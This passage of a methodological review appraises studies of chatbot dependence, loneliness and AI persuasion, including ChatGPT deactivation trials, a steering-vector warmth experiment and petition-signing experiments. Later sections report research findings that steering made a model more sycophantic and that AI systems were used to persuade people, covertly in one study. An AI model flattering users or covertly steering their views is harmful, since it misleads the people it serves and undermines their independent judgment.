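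Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, because clinical observations suggest that it can destabilise vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. These observations can't establish that chatbots were the cause, but it would be a mistake for clinicians to wait for large studies before asking patients about chatbots.

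A short questionnaire can help find people with a serious problem even if most people with high scores are fine. Suppose that 1% of users have a serious problem, and that a questionnaire flags 90% of them and 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, it will flag 9 of the 10 who need help and 99 who don't. A clinician could interview all 108 and find nearly everyone with a problem, but a newspaper that reported all 108 as addicts would overstate the number of people with a problem almost elevenfold.

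Researchers can also use scales to compare changes between groups in a randomised trial, provided the items capture the harm in question. Some researchers want to replace "addiction" with "problematic use", as *Are you on the internet or using screen based devices?* (2025) proposes. The new term is more cautious, but it makes little difference if the items and cut-offs stay the same.

Other measures could test dependence more directly. To test whether people rely on AI for thinking, researchers can take it away and see how well people work without it. Dagnino and colleagues report converging evidence that overreliance on AI erodes people's skills and that their performance declines when AI is unavailable, although two of the studies that examined skills had contrasting results. To test for emotional dependence, researchers can check logs to see whether someone who decided to stop came back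 the next night, and ask a parent or partner whether that person's work, sleep or friendships have suffered.

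## Experiments that take Facebook or ChatGPT away

In a deactivation experiment, researchers usually pay randomly chosen users to stop using a service, and the company or software can record whether they did. But participants know whether they have quit, and those who stand to earn less may drop out.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which randomly chosen users deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those users spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They reported higher well-being, knew less about the news and became less politically polarised. After the experiment they used Facebook much less and valued it less, which suggests that some of their earlier use was a habit they didn't greatly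 miss.

Two of the same economists then worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a far larger version before the 2020 presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), which a journal published in 2026, describes two parallel experiments, one for each platform. Meta placed invitations at the top of users' feeds. The main analysis covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to give it up for $25 a week.

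The researchers randomly assigned 27% of participants to a deactivation group, which was paid $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest formed the control group and were paid $25 to stay off for only the first week. Without that week off, the control group would have known it was the comparison group, and more of its members might have lost interest and dropped out. Because both groups had to stay off for the first week, the experiment measured the effect of five extra weeks away. During those five weeks, about 90% of the control group used the platform on a typical day, compared with 15 to 20% of the deactivation group.

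After the election, participants rated how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the past four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 SD (p < 0.001), and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD (p = 0.016). These estimates are for someone who stays off completely, so the differences between the assigned groups were slightly smaller. An improvement of 0.060 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. It is 22% of the average benefit of psychological interventions in a meta-analysis of 419 trials.

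Seven earlier experiments with breaks of at least a week found an average improvement of 0.11 SD. The largest estimate, 0.47 SD, came from only 140 people. Publication bias would produce this pattern of small studies with large effects, but the experiments also differed in length and in what people gave up.

For Instagram, the estimated benefit was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD. That fits Haidt's concern about young women, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the differences between the four age and sex groups were not quite significant (p = 0.062). For Facebook, people over 35 benefited more than younger users.

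Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data as if they had not run an experiment, first by comparing heavy and light users and then by following the same people over time. Both methods gave estimates that differed unpredictably from the experimental ones and sometimes had the wrong sign. This is a strong reason to distrust the survey correlations that Twenge, Haidt, Orben and Przybylski argued about, whichever side those correlations support.

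The political effects were weaker than in 2018. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) found in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* that staying off either platform had little or no effect on people's political views, dislike of opposing parties or beliefs about election fraud.

### Project Mercury

Meta could not block publication of the election study, and the outside academics had the final say over its analysis and text. The results of an internal deactivation study, code-named Project Mercury, stayed private until they emerged through a lawsuit by US school districts against Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google. In *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a 235-page court filing, the districts' lawyers argue that the companies knew about harms and failed to warn schools and families.

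According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then stopped further work and dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One staff researcher allegedly insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another allegedly compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

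Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. Morris, in *Allegations against Meta*, reports the fuller explanation that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects" and so showed nothing about the actual effect of using Facebook. People who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better without it because they expect to. LegalReader reports that Stone described the study as a pilot for a project planned in stages.

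Stone's objection is serious, but it applies to all deactivation experiments, including the two that Meta later helped to publish. It was a poor reason to keep the results private, since Meta could have improved the design or published them with a warning. The underlying documents were not public when the allegations appeared, so outsiders could not check the sample, the comparison group or the size of the differences. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The week-long experiment would not have answered that question unless teenage girls took part.

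Journals are more likely to leave out studies that find no effect. Methods that correct for this can't be relied on to correct for a company leaving out studies that find harm, which it has a reason to do.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to AI assistants. The Stanford-led team recruited 625 Americans through the survey platform Prolific. All had used ChatGPT for at least a month, spent at least 15 minutes a day on it and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 to avoid AI assistants for 14 days in return for $80, and the other 319 to avoid them for one day in return for $5.71. Everyone could earn another $22.25 for completing the surveys.

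Participants installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants. It also checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, which revealed messages sent from a phone or another computer. The researchers relied on people to admit using a rival assistant on a phone. Of those who completed the final survey, 81% of the treatment group and 92% of the control group had kept to their assigned break.

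The participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks rather than companionship. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations collected. Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether even practical use replaces contact with other people, for example when someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning a parent.

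| Outcome | Difference from control group (SD) | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.099 | 0.028 |
| Social support | 0.104 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | 0.183 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.137 | 0.053 |
| Time spent socialising, from daily surveys | 0.130 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working, from daily surveys | −0.045 | 0.576 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.164 | 0.016 |

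The break had no significant effect on emotional state or wider psychological well-being. Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract that time spent socialising increased significantly. The average difference in socialising time between the groups was not significant, but the gap widened significantly over the two weeks.

The p-value for loneliness implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01 SD, so the true reduction could be twice the estimate or close to zero. The team chose its sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD, three times the estimate.

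Zhao and colleagues preregistered the experiment and report three deviations from the plan. The most important is that they replaced the planned main analysis, which compared final scores after adjusting for scores at the start, with one that used all the survey waves together. They also ran a version of the planned comparison, weighted to account for dropout, and got estimates of similar size and direction. The other two deviations were adding demographic controls, without which they report consistent results, and adding an analysis of the effect on people who complied.

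The plan also affected which results counted as significant. The researchers had specified loneliness and emotional state as separate hypotheses, so they did not correct for testing both. A simple correction would have lowered the threshold to 0.025, which the loneliness result narrowly misses. The Instagram result had a smaller p-value, 0.016, but Allcott and colleagues had planned to adjust it alongside 60 other outcomes, mostly political. The adjusted value was 0.14, and they reported that it missed their threshold. Both teams followed their plans on this point.

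OpenAI helped pay the participants. According to Zhao and colleagues, it had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish, and they had chosen to study ChatGPT before they received the money.

### Who stayed to the end

In the treatment group, 263 people (85.9%) completed the final survey, compared with 237 (74.3%) in the control group. The control group's short break was partly meant to prevent such a gap, and it worked better in the election study.

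| Service removed | Break: treatment and control | Payment: treatment and control | Completed final survey | Gap between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 6 weeks and 1 week | $150 and $25 | 90% | About 2 points |
| Instagram | 6 weeks and 1 week | $150 and $25 | 87% | About 2 points |
| AI assistants | 14 days and 1 day | $80 and $5.71 | 80% | 11.7 points |

Money may partly explain why more people in the control group missed the final survey. People in the ChatGPT treatment group had $80 at stake for two weeks, while those in the control group finished their one-day break and still had a long series of surveys to fill in. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* mentions that a fifth of participants missed the final survey, but not that 82 of those 125 people were in the control group.

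In the worst case, this difference in dropout could hide an increase in loneliness. Suppose that anyone who would have finished as a control would also have finished in the treatment group. Then 11.7/85.9, or 13.6%, of the treatment group's finishers (about 36 people) would have dropped out as controls. Nobody knows who they are, but if they were the least lonely people in the group and loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing them would raise the group's average by about 0.25 SD. The apparent reduction of 0.10 SD would become an increase of 0.15 SD. If they were instead the loneliest, the reduction would be 0.35 SD.

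The researchers can narrow this range because they measured everyone's loneliness before the break. If the extra people were less lonely from the start, adjusting for the first score removes that difference. Only changes that the first score doesn't predict can still bias the result. If first and final scores correlate at 0.8, the standard deviation of the unpredicted part is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times the original. Removing the same share of people then moves the average by only 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 SD, and the range shrinks to between −0.25 and 0.05.

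The interval still includes zero. It would exclude zero only if the correlation were above about 0.92, which is higher than the four-week correlation for the offline-friend questionnaire. The main analysis has some further protection because it also used earlier surveys from people who later dropped out.

The worst case is unlikely, since it puts all 36 extra people at one extreme. To create the whole effect, those 36 would need to have improved by about 0.73 SD more than the other finishers for reasons unrelated to giving up AI, which is hard to believe. But if they had improved by only about 0.08 SD more for such reasons, accounting for it would push the p-value above 0.05. Dropout could therefore easily explain why the result is statistically significant, though probably not the whole effect.

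Zhao and colleagues gave more weight to finishers who resembled the people who left. If only half of the lonely young men in a group finish, for example, each one who finishes counts twice. The similar results are reassuring about dropout related to characteristics recorded at the start. Weighting can't correct for anything the researchers didn't record, such as a bad week at work that made someone both lonelier and less willing to fill in surveys. An estimate with a p-value of 0.03 can also lose its statistical significance while staying about the same size.

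In the much larger Facebook experiment, the range for the emotional-state index excluded zero even in the worst case.

### People know when they have quit

Drug trials use placebos so that patients can't tell which treatment they are getting, but there is no placebo for giving up ChatGPT. People who have gone without it for two weeks know this, and may feel less lonely because they believe a break is healthy. They may also give the answers they think the researchers want. Using a control group that gives up ChatGPT for one day helps a little, because both groups know they are in a study about giving up AI, but people who stop for only a day have little reason to expect a change.

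A general expectation of feeling better probably doesn't explain the results, because it should also have improved participants' mood, and their emotional state did not change significantly. The results are weaker evidence against the possibility that participants guessed the study was about social life and that this guess influenced their answers. They could easily have guessed this, because they were repeatedly asked about loneliness and how many people they had met.

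The follow-up survey gives another reason to be cautious about self-reports. Two weeks after the break, the treatment group reported spending less time on AI than the control group, a difference of 0.43 SD (p < 0.001). But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or minutes. People who gave up AI for two weeks may like to think of themselves as lighter users, and if they underreport their AI use, they may also misreport their loneliness.

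The logs can't prove that they did, because the logs cover only ChatGPT and only the people willing to share them. The estimate for logged time was also so imprecise (p = 0.80) that it is compatible with a large drop, a large rise or no change.

A better control group could be paid the same $80 to give up something else for two weeks, such as online news. Both groups would then give something up, expect some effect from it and have the same financial reason to stay in the study. Researchers could also ask people beforehand what they expect from a break and check whether only those who expected to benefit improve. Neither method blinds participants, but both would make an expectation effect easier to detect.

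### What a break can reveal

The effect of giving something up depends on what replaces it. Phone records from the election study show that people who gave up Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day but used their phones for only 9 fewer. People who gave up Instagram used it for 20 fewer minutes and spent all of that time on other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore compares using Instagram with using other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube, and provides almost no evidence about the effects of less screen time. In 2018, participants reported a larger shift to offline activities, but they were relying on memory.

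In written answers at the end, 7.7% of responses from the group without ChatGPT described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked AI. About 42% described better social interactions, and as many described little or no change. Zhao and colleagues also found that people who socialised more after one week tended to be less lonely after two. That fits their explanation, but they randomised only the break from ChatGPT, so some other change may have caused both the socialising and the lower loneliness.

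If everyday use of AI causes loneliness, heavier users should benefit more from stopping. In the ChatGPT study they didn't, and in the election study heavier Facebook users didn't improve more in emotional state. The ChatGPT researchers relied on people's own estimates of their daily use, which could hide a real difference, but the election study had Meta's logs. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did show a larger fall in loneliness (p = 0.021). Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had become a bigger part of their routines, though early adopters differ from newer users in many other ways.

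Taking AI away also doesn't simply reverse the effects of starting to use it. If someone has lost a few friendships through years of using AI, two weeks without it won't bring them back, and the experiment will understate the harm. Withdrawal symptoms could also hide a benefit of stopping, as Rausch and Haidt argued about short breaks from social media. Trials that assign people to use a chatbot measure the effect of starting, but Zhao and colleagues point out that these trials become harder to run as more people use AI.

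The lasting fall in loneliness is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the treatment group really went back to its old use of ChatGPT, either the break started social habits that continued after it ended or the difference came from something else. Dropout could again explain the difference, because 76% of the treatment group answered the follow-up survey, compared with only 66% of the control group.

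Participants also quit while their friends and colleagues kept using Facebook or ChatGPT, so these experiments would miss the cohort effect that Haidt describes. For example, someone who gives up ChatGPT can ask colleagues for help, but colleagues who still turn to ChatGPT may be less available.

All of these experiments leave out people who refuse the money. Fewer than 1% of the Facebook and Instagram users Meta invited completed the election study, mostly because few people click on such invitations. Zhao and colleagues excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, probably including the people most dependent on it.

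## Month-long trials of chatbots and dependence

Researchers can assign people to talk to a chatbot every day for several weeks and see what changes, rather than taking one away. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial of this kind. Much of the press coverage focused on its link between heavy use and loneliness or dependence, which random assignment cannot explain because participants chose how much they used the chatbot.

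### What the trial randomised

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one form of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which gave nine groups of about 109 people. Everyone was supposed to chat for at least five minutes a day but could chat for as long as they liked. The trial produced over 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day.

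The four outcomes were loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. A companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, gives the source of each scale. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale measures problematic use. The socialising scale covers networks of family and friends, which seldom change much in a month.

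Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes, even though the researchers made 16 comparisons. For each outcome, they made four, comparing each voice with text and two of the conversation types with the third. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 56%.

But the trial could easily have missed a small effect. Each mode had about 327 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 SD between two modes. If first and final scores correlated at 0.8, adjusting for first scores would lower the detectable difference to about 0.13 SD. The study that took ChatGPT away for two weeks found a difference in loneliness of only 0.10 SD.

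### The minutes people chose

Phang and colleagues report that the heaviest users in the trial showed more signs of emotional dependence and socialised less. The MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being in ChatGPT* collects the headlines that followed. New Atlas accurately wrote that heavy use was "tied to" loneliness and dependence. Vice's headline, "People Who Use ChatGPT Too Much Are Becoming Emotionally Addicted to It", made a stronger claim.

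The researchers randomly assigned participants to use voice or text, which made those two groups comparable. But participants chose how long to chat, so people who chatted for 30 minutes a day may have differed from the start from people who chatted for five. If lonely people chatted for ten minutes a day and everyone else for five, the heavy users would be lonelier at the end of the month even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, because they were lonelier at the start.

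Adjusting for participants' loneliness at the start removes the error caused by those initial differences, but not errors caused by later events, such as a break-up in the second week. The link between heavy use and problematic use also arises partly from how problematic use is measured, because the scale includes questions about things that heavy users do.

Adjusting for minutes can even spoil the comparison that the researchers did randomise. Phang and colleagues report that voice went with better emotional well-being "when controlling for usage duration". Suppose again that ChatGPT has no effect on loneliness, but that people talk to it for twice as long when it has a voice:

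| | Minutes a day with text | Minutes a day with voice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lonely people | 10 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 5 | 10 |

An analyst who holds use constant at ten minutes will compare lonely people in the text group with people in the voice group who aren't lonely. Voice will appear to protect against loneliness even though it had no effect. This may not be what happened in the trial, but comparing the groups as assigned avoids the problem, and that comparison showed no significant effect.

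The trial also had no group without a chatbot. If everyone's loneliness had fallen over the month, the cause could have been ChatGPT, the time of year, or some people having joined during an unusually lonely week. ChatGPT could also have harmed all nine groups equally, so the lack of differences between them doesn't show that it is harmless.

### Reading three million conversations by machine

Trial participants may not resemble the people who talk to ChatGPT most. OpenAI therefore also analysed over 3 million real conversations, using 25 automated classifiers. Each classifier is a language model prompt containing one question, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name, to be answered yes, no or unsure.

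Five broad classifiers check for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence. The other 20 check for more specific behaviour by the user or the chatbot, but they run only if a related broad classifier flags the conversation. This reduces computation, but the specific classifiers never run on a conversation that the broad ones miss.

To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations, which limited how well the team could check the results. Phang and colleagues tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples and found that the results correlated with users' survey answers. They expected some mistakes and treated the results as a description of general patterns. That is reasonable for classifiers checked this lightly, but the label "potentially dependent" describes the wording of a conversation and is not a diagnosis of the user.

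The team compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The classifiers detected more emotional content in the power users' conversations, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of it. The two groups differed much less in their survey answers. The survey drew 4,076 replies, but it appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

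In a separate sample of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text. This doesn't show that voice makes people emotional, because these users had chosen voice, and people who want to discuss their feelings may prefer to speak. Voice had no significant effect on the four outcomes when the trial assigned it at random. The trial's questionnaires and the classifiers measure different things, so the results don't strictly conflict, but only the trial can separate the effect of voice from the reasons people choose it.

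### Word games and strangers

Two smaller trials included people who had no chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Word games are a better comparison than doing nothing because both groups had a daily task and spent the same length of time in the study. Replika had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships.

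With about 90 people per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.41 SD. Adjusting for first scores that correlate with final scores at 0.8 reduces the detectable difference to about 0.25 SD. Even then, the trial would have had only about a 20% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.10 SD.

None of the seven hypotheses that Guingrich and Graziano preregistered was simply that Replika would change loneliness more than word games would. Six concerned differences among the people using Replika. The seventh predicted that Replika users would be no more likely to keep using it after the study than the word-game group would be to keep playing. A prediction of no difference is easy to confirm with a small sample.

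The paper gives more attention to a pattern within the Replika group. People who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that it affected their social lives more. Guingrich and Graziano call this a key mechanism, but they didn't randomise how much people wanted company or how human they thought Replika was, so this has the same weakness as the link with minutes. Their impact score also ignored direction, so someone who thought Replika had helped a friendship could get the same score as someone who thought it had damaged one.

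*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026) reports the second trial. For two weeks, 296 first-semester university students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The trial was preregistered, but with about 100 people per group, it too could have missed a small benefit from the chatbot. Unlike a comparison with word games, though, it shows that two weeks of texting a real person was enough to reduce loneliness.

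A chatbot may still relieve loneliness for a short time. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) measured loneliness before and after people talked to an AI companion, and compared the change with the effects of talking to a person, watching videos or doing nothing. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the student trial, told 404 Media that people do feel better right after talking to a chatbot, but compared this to eating candy. People can feel less lonely right after a conversation without any lasting change, so researchers need to say when they measured loneliness.

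### Assigning the dose of friendliness

The most informative trial varied the chatbot's personality. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the behaviour of the language model Llama 3.1 with a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity. Adding the vector made the model warm, chatty and interested in a relationship, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five vector strengths, from −1 to +1. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

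The researchers randomly assigned this dose, unlike the minutes of use in the OpenAI and MIT trial, and participants could not easily change it. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot to be friendlier may leave the condition they were assigned. In simulated conversations, such requests changed the style of chatbots with written instructions by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, but changed the strongly steered model by less than 0.25 points.

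Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. They preregistered the trial, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold versions |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 points |
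| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, well-being) | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health (loneliness, social connections) | 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Warmth made people more attached to the model without making them feel better or worse in general. The interval for emotional health is narrow enough to exclude an effect as large as the 0.060 SD improvement from leaving Facebook. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth and fell at the highest setting, where the model's displays of emotion may have put people off.

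Kirk and colleagues interpret the results as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which also happens in addiction. They measured wanting by how much participants agreed with a single statement about feeling sad that the week's conversations had finished. Agreement rose over the month mainly because it jumped in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good. The statement meant something different by then, and some of the sadness may have been about the end of a paid study that 93% of participants enjoyed. The study ended for everyone, so this can't explain the average difference between warm and cold models, but it makes the rise over time a poor sign of growing dependence.

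The team also classified 23% of participants as showing "signals of dependency formation" because their wanting rose while their liking fell. "Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, since any upward slope in wanting and any downward slope in liking counted, however small. Wanting rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%, so if the two were unrelated, 28% would show both, more than the 23% observed. Warm models did make the pattern more common, by about one extra person in 23.

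A behavioural test gave a less clear result. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Because the pay was fixed, participants who said goodbye did so in unpaid time. About 44% said goodbye, with no significant difference between the warm and cold groups. Goodbyes were common even with the coldest model, and 16% of the people who said goodbye to it felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. Saying goodbye may reflect politeness as much as attachment.

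According to the paper's abstract, four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. The randomized comparison supports only the narrower claim that a warm chatbot was no better than a cold one. To judge the effect of use itself, the team had to compare these participants with 1,506 others who talked to the model only once. People who discussed politics for a month ended with emotional health 0.09 SD better than the one-time group's, while those who discussed their feelings did no better than that group. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so something other than the conversations may explain the difference.

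### Warmth or flattery

Steering the model towards relationships also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% across a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. The trial therefore can't show whether people became attached to the model because it was warm or because it agreed with them.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) isolates sycophancy more directly. It reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants in total. The longitudinal study randomly assigned people to get advice from a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to a control group with no AI. Comparing the neutral group with the control group shows the effect of using a chatbot for advice, and comparing the sycophantic group with the neutral group shows what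 sycophancy adds. None of the other month-long trials could separate these two effects.

The main finding, stated in the title, is about how people come to feel about dealing with others. This is more relevant to the worry about AI replacing friends than a general loneliness score. But it is still an attitude, and someone can find friends more tiresome for a while and still see them just as often.

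### Whether loneliness comes first

Trials of a few weeks are too short to show someone slowly drifting away from friends over a year. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over 12 months. People who increased their social use of chatbots were lonelier later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. But on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected, although feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later.

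Both could be true if chatbots affect a passing sense of isolation but not the state of someone's relationships. The difference could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn tested two measures in two directions, making four tests, and they describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* states that even small increases in chatbot use made a difference on "measures of loneliness", but only one of the two measures showed a difference.

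*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to AI characters, for about a year. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, only 439 (37%) answered the second. How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later (β = −0.03, p = 0.51). The paper emphasises an indirect path, in which heavy early users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the second survey had slightly lower well-being and spent less time with other people.

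Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey, so the second half of that path doesn't show change over time. Depression might have led someone to see fewer friends, talk to AI characters more and report lower well-being by then. The indirect links were also tiny, at −0.02 to −0.03. The p-values were 0.025 to 0.048 for the links from early use through later use, and 0.001 to 0.004 for those from later use through time with people.

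### Where the designs agree

| Study | People and length | What the researchers randomised | Result for well-being or social life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 for 4 weeks | Text or voice, type of conversation | No significant effect |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 for 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No significant effect |
| *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* | 296 for 2 weeks | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | Only the fellow student reduced loneliness |
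| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 for 4 weeks | Warmth, topic, memory | No effect of warmth |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | 3,075 in five studies | Three styles of AI or no AI | Other people seemed more effortful and less satisfying |
| Folk and Dunn | Over 2,000 for a year | Nothing | More use predicted loneliness on one of two measures |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 after a year | Nothing | No direct link, small indirect ones |

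In the four trials that measured general loneliness or social health, a few weeks of assigned chatbot use made little difference to either. These results are consistent with the small fall in loneliness among people who gave up ChatGPT, because two of the trials compared one kind of chatbot with another and the other two were too small to detect an effect of that size.

The finding that heavy users are worse off also recurs in the OpenAI and MIT trial, the ChatGPT conversations and, less consistently, the two year-long surveys. But in all of these studies, people decided for themselves how much to use a chatbot, so if lonely people choose to use chatbots more, the studies will all find this link. The economists who studied Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election found that comparing heavy users with light ones could give an effect with the wrong sign.

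The marginal results need the most caution because the study tested many outcomes. Kirk and colleagues tested 16 outcomes against three randomised features, for a total of 48 comparisons. About two of these would be expected to give false positives even if no feature had any effect. They grouped the outcomes into five families and used a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The effects of warmth on feeling understood and on sadness are clearly significant (p < 0.001), but its effects on reliance and willingness to share personal information are only just significant (p = 0.04). The finding that people who discussed their feelings had emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed politics is also marginal (p = 0.03).

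None of these trials randomised how many minutes a day people spent with a chatbot. Researchers could assign some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour, or send daily reminders to a random half and compare everyone who got them with everyone who didn't. Either design would show whether longer use makes ordinary people lonelier or more dependent. It would reveal less about people who already talk to a chatbot for hours and can't stop, because assigned use may affect people differently from compulsive use.

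## Attitudes, actions and automated scores in AI persuasion studies

Persuasion experiments can be much shorter than trials of dependence. In a typical experiment, a participant rates a political statement from 0 to 100, discusses it for about ten minutes with an AI that argues for one side, and rates it again. The researchers compare the change in ratings with the change in a control group that discussed something else.

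The shift on the scale measures a change in attitudes, but people who worry about AI persuasion mostly worry about actions, such as voting, donating or buying. The shift is a proxy for those actions, as the noise blast was for aggression in violent game experiments. Before 2026, researchers had rarely measured attitudes and actions in the same AI experiment.

### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both attitudes and actions in two preregistered experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. They randomly assigned each person one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes with an AI instructed to get them to sign. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral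 subject such as recycling. Afterwards everyone had the chance to sign. The team counted a signature only if the person entered a name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and pressed the button.

The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organisation about 8 pence more of their bonus. The effect was weaker on a tedious task in which people clicked up to 100 times to earn money for the organisation. The AI added about two clicks, and this increase was no longer significant without the data from the child poverty petition.

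In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 SD, while signing rose by 19.7 percentage points. Signing is a yes-or-no outcome, so its standard deviation is at most 50 points, which makes the rise at least 0.39 SD. Someone who saw only the attitude scores would have called the effect small.

Some of the rise in signing may have little to do with AI. Nobody asked the control group to sign anything, and a simple request from a person might also have collected signatures. A demand effect may also have contributed, although giving a real name and email address takes more commitment than ticking a box. People in the experiments were also paid to stay in the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that covert persuasion moved attitudes by just 0.034 SD over eight weeks of more ordinary chatbot use.

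### How much a correlation of 0.05 proves

The first petition experiment had 15 conditions, combining five AI models with three kinds of persuasive instructions. Conditions that raised support more showed little tendency to collect more signatures, with a correlation of 0.05 between the two effects. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that comparisons based on attitudes may be misleading about behaviour.

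Fifteen points are too few to show that a correlation is zero. With fifteen points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, and with eight it runs from −0.60 to 0.79. Combining the two experiments gives a correlation of 0.09 and an interval from −0.37 to 0.51, so a moderate correlation is still possible.

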